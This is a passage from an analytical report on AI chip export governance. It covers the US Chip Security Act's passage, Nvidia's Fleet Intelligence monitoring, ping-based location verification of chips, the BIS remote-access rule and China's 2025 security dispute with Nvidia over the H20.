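The Congressional Budget Office assumed that the work would take ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. These employees would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress. Ten officials could not visit many data centres, so exporters, their customers and any auditors they hired would do most of the checking. The Budget Office counted the demand for information as a federal mandate on companies that need no export licence, but expected it to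 cost them less in total than $214 million a year, the threshold for special scrutiny of such mandates.

### What happened to workload verification

In the second stage of the May 2025 bill, Commerce would have a year from enactment to study which mechanisms to add to location verification. The options included workload verification and methods to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce found a mechanism appropriate, it would have to require it on exported chips within two more years.

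Before introducing the bill, Foster had told Reuters that he also wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, which would have been close to offline licensing. The bill as introduced went no further than the study, but it gave Commerce a legal way to move from checking a chip's location to checking what it was computing or reducing its performance. One stated purpose of the study was to serve any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary of Commerce thought appropriate. A future Secretary might have used that purpose to justify checks on dangerous training, at least in foreign data centres.

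The July draft no longer included workload verification or the modification of smuggled chips in the study. It kept the clause on broader security and foreign policy objectives, which the June 2026 amendment omits. Under the amendment, Commerce would study better ways to detect diversion, protect American technology leadership and respond to feedback from industry. It could still examine any method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, but it would not have to adopt what it found.

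The drafters also wrote that the section does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here would mean a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The section also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. Neither clause prohibits Commerce from requiring these things. The amendment leaves Commerce's other powers under export law intact, so a future administration might try to use them to impose a stronger mechanism.

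The concerns about a kill switch that led to these edits are reasonable. Buyers have good reason to look for another supplier if they know the US government can switch off their data centres, and a kill switch is a valuable target for hackers. But the cuts went further than these concerns required. Workload verification need not disable anything, and the original bill only told Commerce to study it.

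The bill has kept a modest reward for better security. The July draft suggested faster licensing for products with enhanced mechanisms. The June amendment would require Commerce to recommend to Congress ways of loosening export controls on chips with approved mechanisms, but nobody would have to adopt the recommendations. This is a weak form of the exemption that RAND had explored.

### No rule on dangerous training

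The main duty applies when someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user or use within a foreign country. The May 2025 bill set this limit implicitly, by requiring the mechanism to be present before one of those events. The June 2026 amendment adds a clause that nothing in it directs Commerce to "apply any requirements or regulations" to covered chips in the United States. An American frontier developer would encounter the scheme only through data centres abroad.

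None of these three texts contains a limit on training runs, a compute threshold, a duty to test models or a reference to AI safety. The closest provision in the original bill was workload verification, but its aim was to prevent unauthorised use of exported chips. The June amendment does address one danger from AI. It would require the Secretary of Defense to report every year on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force uses AI and exploits access to American and allied semiconductors.

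Enforcement would therefore depend on who has the chip and where. Storing an unused chip in a Shanghai warehouse could break the rule, while a very large and dangerous training run in an approved Malaysian data centre would not be flagged if all the chips were accounted for.

The grounds for suspending the scheme are also about competition. Commerce would have to assess every year how American chips compare with foreign ones. With 30 days' notice to Congress, it could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the scheme. Foreign chips would also be a problem for a safety limit, since a developer could train on them instead, but the natural response would be to bring them under the limit. The bill would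 instead let Commerce give up the tracking to protect American sales.

### Who supports it, and why

The bill's leading supporters mostly talk about China. After the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, chairman Brian Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that "this is about winning the AI Arms Race". He mentioned the use of AI chips on battlefields and in decisions about nuclear weapons. Moolenaar, in the same statement, wanted to "defend our advantage over China" and protect American jobs. Huizenga made a more technical case, presenting the bill as a way to spread good security practice. He and Moolenaar both linked it to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Moolenaar said the bill would implement location verification.

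FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group with hawkish views on China, endorsed the bill because it would make export controls more effective and keep the most advanced American technology from adversaries. The bill's original House sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who often criticises large companies, also wants each exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". She and Mast can agree on this even if they agree on little else, because the bill requires very little of companies inside the United States.

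The campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation best known for its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, has also supported the bill. Its support is the best reason to ask whether the scheme could improve safety in ways the bill's text doesn't mention. Less smuggling could leave fewer organisations able to attempt the largest training runs. Commerce and the chipmakers could also gain experience with registers, signed replies from chips and responding to tampering, all of which a later agreement on training would need.

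Neither benefit is certain. The first depends on American companies using their lead to be cautious, although they also compete with each other. The practical experience would be more useful to a safety regime if it included some measurement of computation, but the drafters dropped the requirement that Commerce study this. A safety group may still reasonably prefer this bill to no bill, because it would provide a better export control and perhaps some experience that could be used later.

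### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has warned that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The phrase appears in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who opposes the bill. In December 2026, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said much the same about tracking chips.

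Foster, who worked as a particle physicist and designed chips before he entered Congress, disputed from the beginning that tracking was infeasible. He told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Nvidia's later conduct gives his view some support, because the company requires foreign neoclouds to install Fleet Intelligence, which, Eastland reported, can locate processors for US government audits.

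"Untested" is a fairer criticism. Software that helps an honest operator keep an inventory may fail against someone trying to deceive it, and a government rule has to work against such people. The bill's drafters seem to have accepted part of this objection. The June amendment allows audits and company statements, so at least one method of compliance is plainly feasible. It is unclear how much smuggling these easier methods would catch. If an inspector visits twice a year, someone could remove the chips in the months between visits.

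The Townhall column also makes an economic argument. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the export rules for weapons, after reports that American firms might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. The columnist voted for the 1998 measure, now considers it a mistake, and expects tracking and the other proposed controls to push chip buyers away in the same way. CNAS had started from a similar complaint about broad export controls but reached the opposite conclusion about security features.

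The satellite case is a warning, but it is only loosely comparable to this bill. Congress changed the legal status of the whole product, whereas the Chip Security Act adds a check to sales that Commerce already controls. The column cites Huawei's shipments of AI accelerators in China, which rose from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Those buyers already had limited access to the best American chips, so their choices are weak evidence of what a customer in Malaysia or the Gulf would do if asked to accept a location check. The objection is stronger for the two other bills in the package, which restrict what companies can sell.

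Some opposition may also be financially motivated. Manufacturers get paid for a chip even if the buyer later smuggles it, so better tracking could reduce their sales. The industry may still be right about false alarms and lost customers, but this incentive is a reason to prefer test results to manufacturers' claims for or against tracking.

### Passage through Congress

Huizenga first tried to attach the measure to the defence bill in 2025. A draft amendment from that August would have given Commerce a year to require a mechanism for verifying location (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The measure did not become law that year, and the sponsors returned to the separate bill. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to send it to the full House, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill. By then the drafters had extended the deadline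 and widened the list of acceptable methods, which probably made the bill easier to support.

The bill's next route was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence policy law that sponsors like to attach other measures to because Congress passes it every year. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 on 10 June. *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reports that in July senior senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills in a package of amendments. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over such exports. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

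The defence bill faced more opposition than the chip measures. Senate Democrats voted in July against starting debate on it because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. The House passed its own version later that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill passed by the full House with one that had passed only in committee in the Senate.

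By November the Senate version included all three chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Democrats had just won control of the next Congress, and Hakeem Jeffries, their House leader, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final text. Scrutiny of Nvidia's export compliance gave the sponsors a good opportunity to press for a vote. Foster wrote that it was "time to get it across the finish line". The Trump administration had given lawmakers technical advice on some of the measures but had not endorsed them.

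The last approval the negotiators needed was from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which has authority over export controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report of 3 December that he had signalled his support for the first time. Eastland, citing people familiar with the private negotiations, reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that the three bills had changed very little. In the version she described, Commerce would require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on exported advanced AI chips.

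At that point the Chip Security Act was still not law. The negotiators had yet to release the final text, both chambers had to pass the defence package, and the president had to sign it. The odds were good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But a year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House backing, that helped remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence package. That act would have given American customers priority over buyers in China for advanced chips.

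## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and what location checks can show

On 30 November 2026, a few days before congressional leaders agreed on the Chip Security Act, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia describing the service as a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia first offered the service to help operators spot overheated, idle or failing chips, so most of the data it collects has little to do with location.

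### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence combines a small program on each server, called an agent, with a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent reads each chip's power use, temperature, workload level and errors, along with the condition of the links between chips. It sends these readings (telemetry) to the cloud service, and the customer sees them on a dashboard. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, describing it as "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and made it generally available for free in May 2026.

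The agent is read-only, so it cannot slow a chip, change its settings or turn it off. Nvidia also denies that its chips contain kill switches. It publishes the agent's source code, and customers can save sample output on their own machines to see what the agent would send. A foreign buyer can therefore check the agent fairly well, but the chip's circuits and Nvidia's cloud service are harder to inspect.

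The service adds attestation on newer chips. Every day, or on demand, the agent requests measurements of firmware and configuration from the chip. The chip signs them with a certificate stored on the device, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. A pass indicates that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered the software it depends on. According to Nvidia, this works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation, so the evidence is weaker for many of the chips that have been abroad longest.

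Attestation establishes which chip is replying, but an auditor also needs to know where the chip is. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", sets of machines that the customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits. If the location is whatever the customer entered at enrolment, BIS will get only the customer's own claim, whereas an independent measurement would give it some evidence against a customer who lies.

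### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from House committees about whether its chips had reached China illegally. Nvidia had joined other companies in calling chip tracking untested. The change of position may owe more to pressure from Washington than to any new technical result.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a much larger estimate, over 450,000, for the number of advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers are also probably not the ones BIS most wants to find, because the service was voluntary until the announcement, and a company that planned to divert its chips had no reason to use it.

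The new requirement should reach some less willing customers, but Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that removes the agent, which would be a serious threat to a growing business, but it has not said that it will. The Chip Security Act would give this kind of monitoring legal backing.

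The requirement also depends on the type of customer. American neoclouds may still decline the service, and so may foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, as far as the announcement indicates. Smugglers could therefore avoid the requirement by not describing themselves as cloud providers. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). A location check might have exposed such a scheme if someone had enrolled the servers, or if Nvidia had noticed that they weren't enrolled.

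Honest buyers may accept the tool if it helps them get chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American hardware company with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt it if that helped win approval for sales. He also worried that the broader new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Customers there who had already passed background checks faced another layer of compliance, while companies headquartered in the United States were exempt from some of it.

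### Timing a chip's reply

The most promising way to check a chip's location remotely is to measure how long the chip takes to respond, which researchers call delay-based or ping-based location verification. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended this approach in *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result, and the server records the round-trip time. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

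Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Half of the round trip is the outward journey, so a reply that takes t milliseconds limits the distance d between server and chip to

d ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t km.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 800 km of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to go there and back through fibre.

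| Round trip to Singapore | Greatest possible distance by fibre | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | No |
| 8 ms | 800 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | No |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes |

The last row does not show that the chip is in China, because a chip across the water in Malaysia could take 40 milliseconds to answer if the network was congested, the cable took a detour or the signing was slow. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, because delays can make a chip seem further away but never closer. If all the replies are slow, someone needs to investigate.

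The speed in the formula is an assumption about the connection. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator might treat an 8-millisecond reply as placing the chip within 1,200 km, which would still rule out Shenzhen. Chips near a border are harder to place. If a chip replies to a server in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 200 km of the server, including part of China. Replies to several servers can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them, but a data centre close to China may need a server very near it to show which side of the border the chip is on.

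El Español compares the idea to Apple's Find My service, which shows users where their phones are. The ping method is less precise, because it only rules out places that are too far away, leaving a region where the chip could be. IAPS argues that this is enough for export enforcement. The controls usually depend on which country the chip is in, and a satellite-navigation reading, though much more precise, would be easier to fake.

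IAPS also found that chipmakers could probably do all this in software, for less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. This estimate covers the verification system, but not the cost of sending investigators to every data centre with a suspicious result.

The method has some general weaknesses. A signature identifies a chip only while its private key stays inside it, and someone with physical access may be able to extract the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that pings also reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers often divert chips before anybody installs them,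 so regulators need to know when each chip should first come online and treat a missing first reply as a warning.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that someone could easily route pings through proxy networks or disable them. The proxy objection is weak against a timed and signed reply, since sending the signal through another machine adds delay. The disabling objection is better, because an owner can disconnect the chip and a diverted chip may never reply. Location checks work against this only if a missing reply has consequences, such as an inspection or a halt in further sales.

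Even a perfect location check can't show what chips are being used for. Two data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, could both reply to the Singapore server in 3 milliseconds, even if one was forecasting the weather and the other was training a model capable of helping people make biological weapons.

### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

Whether the ping method is better than sending inspectors depends partly on cost. In an October 2026 interview, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed its study comparing five categories of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools and geolocation. The study, by CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, counted satellite positioning, timed pings and estimates based on which networks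 a chip connects to as geolocation.

They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Avellar illustrates the security problem with video, which a dishonest owner could stage or generate with AI.

This result raises doubts about Fleet Intelligence because the service, as Nvidia describes it, looks most like an inventory management tool, a category that CSET did not consider secure enough. Nvidia could add timed pings, and the attestation on its newer chips would give it a good start. But until Nvidia explains how the service establishes location, the arguments for pings don't necessarily apply to the product that foreign neoclouds must install.

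To compare costs, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is a stronger result than an average would be, because it holds whichever of the simulated scenarios is most accurate.

A large part of the reason is probably that pings are easier to repeat than inspections. Once someone has set up the servers and software, a server could ping all 100,000 chips now under Fleet Intelligence every day at very little extra cost, while each inspection requires another visit. Shavit assumed that one inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, so inspecting every chip once a year would take 100 inspectors, and a chip could disappear the day after the visit.

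The simulations cannot show how well pings would work against a determined smuggler, because they depend on assumptions about costs and detection. Nobody has run the system against real smuggling networks long enough to test those assumptions. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the method has "serious limitations that reduce its usefulness", and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the added cost would deter. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria, and that physical inspections supplement pings, especially to follow up suspicious results.

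The amount of smuggling is equally uncertain. Public cases have revealed more than ten schemes, which sets a minimum. The true number of smuggled chips could be twice the known number or ten times it, depending on whether investigators have found half of them or a tenth.

### The remote-access rule

A location check would find nothing wrong with a chip that stayed in Malaysia for its whole working life but did all its computing for a company in Beijing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this kind of remote use became a business. As BIS tightened controls on sales to China, several Southeast Asian countries rose quickly among the importers of advanced American chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad.

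The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with the remote-access rule, which took effect eleven days before Nvidia's announcement. The rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau more than a set amount of computing power.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals around 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier inspection example, those chips would need about five months for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit can also apply to linked data centres used as one pool, so an operator cannot avoid it just by dividing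 the chips between buildings.

The data centre's customers therefore matter as much as its address. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the records an exporter should keep, including whether people or companies from the restricted countries own or control the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter has a red flag to resolve before going ahead. The rule also covers changes after delivery. A data centre that starts with Brazilian customers and later rents the same chips to a Chinese company may need a new authorisation. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

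According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule can also cover a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if someone files a report with BIS. The drafters evidently considered what the computation is for, but they did not set a general limit on training. A company from an unrestricted country could use 100,000 H100s in the same data centre to train a more dangerous model without triggering this control.

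It is uncertain whether the rule will survive a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed the law had to change first. BIS now says that some remote-access arrangements already violated an older rule about chips exported "for an entity" in China, including cases where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the new rules into statute.

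BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that officials disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The rule's declared purpose was to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions, which is an export-control purpose.

### What enforcement gains and what safety gains

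Location checks and the remote-access rule cover different ways for a Chinese company to obtain computing power. Timed pings can help BIS notice chips that have left the permitted country, while customer checks can show who is renting the chips that stayed, so neither can replace the other. Hoefer is right that knowing a GPU is in Singapore is of little use without knowing who controls what it runs. He prefers closer scrutiny of customers and resellers, but that would still benefit from an inexpensive way to detect when chips a reseller claims to hold are gone.

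A tool can be worth having for export enforcement even if some smugglers beat it. Avellar argues that it only has to make evasion harder, and suggests starting with pings and using video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. This division of work makes sense because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. It would be better if someone other than Nvidia ran the checks, since Nvidia earns money from the sales being checked. Avellar proposes accredited third-party auditors as one option, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

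The direct benefit to safety is much smaller. Catching smugglers may keep some chips out of dangerous training runs, but the largest known clusters belong to companies that bought their chips legally and would pass a location check. Avellar's report includes a category called end-use verification, but the near-term method it describes is to compare a customer's stated purpose with public information about its business. This may expose a suspicious buyer, but it would not show how large a model the buyer is training.

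Fleet Intelligence's telemetry may be more useful for safety than its location data. The service already collects some of the signals that workload classifiers use, at least from cooperative operators. A regulator could in principle ask for an analysis of those signals to find large undeclared training runs, though Nvidia has announced no such use. The operator also controls the server on which the agent runs, so an operator hiding a training run could tamper with the readings. A valid attestation of the chip's firmware would not prove that the rest of the telemetry was accurate.

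Location checks could also help with Shavit's scheme, which relied on inspectors knowing where all the relevant chips were. Timed replies could confirm that registered chips were still in the data centres their owners had declared, so inspectors could concentrate on any that were not confirmed. Avellar likewise suggests that export enforcement could be used to test ways of verifying future AI agreements. This would be useful if the other parties had some reason to trust the servers and keys.

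## China's reaction: the H20 security dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track its H20 chips or turn them off remotely. This was sixteen months before Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The CAC published no evidence that the H20 had either feature. The dispute still matters for chip governance because a worldwide limit on training would need China's consent, and China is unlikely to consent if it thinks the hardware gives the United States control over its data centres.

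### What the regulator said

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the US government restricted its better chips. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July. Reuters reported in the week of the summons that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC, according to *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* from the German broadcaster DW. The CAC therefore acted just as large sales were about to resume.

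In a public statement of only a few sentences, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, according to the translation published by TRT World (2025). It also said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features on exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The CAC invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. According to People's Daily Online's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), it wanted an explanation and supporting documents.

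The CAC did not name the lawmakers or their bill. Trivium China's policy briefing *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) points to Bill Foster's proposal from that May and to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released the week before the summons. DW points to Tom Cotton's bill, also from May. Foster and Cotton were both backing the Chip Security Act, which then combined location checks with a study of ways to modify smuggled chips. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The CAC therefore described the American debate fairly accurately, although Congress had not passed any of these measures.

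The case against the H20 itself was much weaker. The CAC named no expert, test or specific flaw. Tracking technology could be "mature", in the sense that engineers know how to build it, without Nvidia having put it in this chip. Foster had said that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products. The CAC may have had that remark in mind, but it didn't say so in its statement.

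CTILS's *Experts* (2025), a round-up of reactions from the next day, quotes Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry. Pan defended the summons as normal international practice, but he was careful about the backdoor claim and discussed the damage to Nvidia only as what would follow if its chips "really have backdoor risks".

### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia denied the accusation at once. Its spokesperson said that its chips had no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). The following week the company published a longer reply in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that the post also urged American policymakers to abandon their proposals for hardware controls. Nvidia was trying to reassure Chinese customers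 and to discourage Congress from requiring features that would alarm them.

Nvidia mainly argued that a kill switch is a permanent weakness, because anyone who learns to operate it can shut down every chip that has one. The company cited the Clipper chip, in which researchers had found flaws that could let attackers tamper with the system. Nvidia also rejected the comparison with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use them. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

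This is a good argument against remote shutdown but a weaker one against a location check, which gives whoever requests it no control over the chip. The post also did not explain how the H20 handled identity keys or signed replies, which a ping-based check would use. The "no spyware" claim might cover secret tracking, but a regulator worried about a later tracking rule would also want to know what a software update could add.

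Nvidia's denial could not prove that the H20 had no backdoor, because a company hiding one would also deny it. In its post, Nvidia recommended "independent validation" as part of good security but did not offer Chinese engineers a way to inspect the chip's circuits or firmware.

Nvidia's later conduct weakened one of its reassurances. In 2025 it defended monitoring software that customers use with their knowledge and consent, but since November 2026, a foreign neocloud that refuses consent may have to find another supplier. Nvidia has kept its promise about kill switches.

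### What Chinese buyers did

In the weeks before 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies discouraging purchases of the H20, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest against using the chip in government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private firms. One would expect this if officials were worried about a shutdown, which would do the most harm in such work.

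Later that year the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. People's Daily Online's *China always opposes discriminatory practices against specific countries* (2025) records that foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian neither confirmed nor denied the report and referred the question to the competent authorities.

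The Chinese government also had a commercial reason to warn buyers off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the government had used earlier American controls to justify large investments in domestic chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. A security warning about Nvidia would send these companies more customers even if the H20 was safe, so the notices are consistent with both a security motive and a commercial one.

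The H200 makes it easier to tell them apart. It is much more powerful than the H20, but both are Hopper-generation chips from Nvidia, so a fear that Nvidia or the US government could control the H20 should also apply to the H200. If Chinese authorities let companies buy the H200 anyway, that fear was probably not decisive.

The US government made the H200 eligible for licensed export to China in December 2025. There are signs that Chinese demand for it was strong, though most of them come at second hand:

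- In November 2026, Reuters reported that 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong and that Chinese authorities were approving them for entry to the mainland. The question put to the foreign ministry did not name the model. 孟 (2026), in *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*, reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said only that China's position was consistent.
- Another Reuters review covered more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and similar documents, with a combined value above $3.2 billion. Many of the projects relied on restricted Nvidia chips, including the H100 and H200, and some involved local governments and universities. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026), a summary of the review, says the total includes investments that were only planned.
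- *The New York Times* traced nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies by matching serial numbers in Chinese regulatory filings with manufacturers' records, as DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal* recounts. Warranties on most of the H100 and H200 servers began before licensed H200 exports were allowed.

Together, these reports suggest that many Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips after the CAC's warning, though they may not have trusted them. A university that needs to train a model this year may reasonably accept a small risk that someone will disable its chips later, but a military command centre should not.

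On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, who was briefly Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, including the H200. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reports that when Guo was asked six days later whether China was negotiating to buy less advanced chips, he again referred to its existing position. He did not repeat the CAC's complaint about backdoors.

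### Official comment on the later American measures

Chinese officials have mostly treated the Chip Security Act as one of several hostile trade measures. When senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, the Chinese government denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Korea Times describes repeated complaints that American lawmakers were using the three bills to turn trade and technology into weapons. Because these complaints cover all three bills, it is hard to tell from them what officials think of location tracking in particular.

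In Global Times' *China to closely follow progress of relevant legislation, carefully assess its impact*, the commerce ministry was commenting on a group of House bills that included the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The ministry said China opposed any stretching of the concept of national security or abuse of export controls.

Officials used almost the same words in November 2026 about the American rule on remote access to chips, but they reacted more strongly. Guo called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction here means that the United States applies its own law to dealings between China and third countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened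 countermeasures if the United States went ahead, but also asked for consultation.

Nvidia's tracking requirement, announced two weeks later, seems to have drawn no public response from Chinese officials in its first days. On 3 December, the foreign ministry was asked about Jensen Huang's admission to Congress that some Nvidia chips had reached China. It said that it was not aware of the details and that its position was unchanged, according to Hindustan Times' *China says ‘not aware of specifics’*. The question was about smuggling, so the answer is not evidence of Chinese views of Fleet Intelligence.

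One reason for the silence may be that the requirement affects few lawful buyers in China, since Nvidia had already stopped its licensed Hopper shipments. If those sales resumed, a Chinese cloud company might have to install the software, which would give the CAC a concrete case to consider. *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, stresses that the tool is not a remote switch. However, the operating data it sends to Nvidia's cloud might well fall under the laws that the CAC cited in 2025.

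### The buyer's trust problem

Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys 10,000 American chips and wants to know whether anyone abroad can disable them. It can watch the network for unexpected messages and test the chips under many conditions. These checks could reveal a hidden shutdown feature, but they could also miss one that stays inactive until it is triggered.

A backdoor's trigger could be a secret 128-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need around 10²² years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A state laboratory could instead open a chip and study its circuits, but finding one clean chip in a batch of 10,000 would not prove that the other 9,999 were identical.

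Firmware creates a further difficulty because the manufacturer can change it after the sale. A chip that accepts only software signed with Nvidia's key is well protected against ordinary hackers, but whoever controls the key can later change how the chip works. A Chinese regulator could therefore reasonably believe that Nvidia was able to restrict a chip's use, as it had with cryptocurrency mining, even without evidence that it had done so with the H20.

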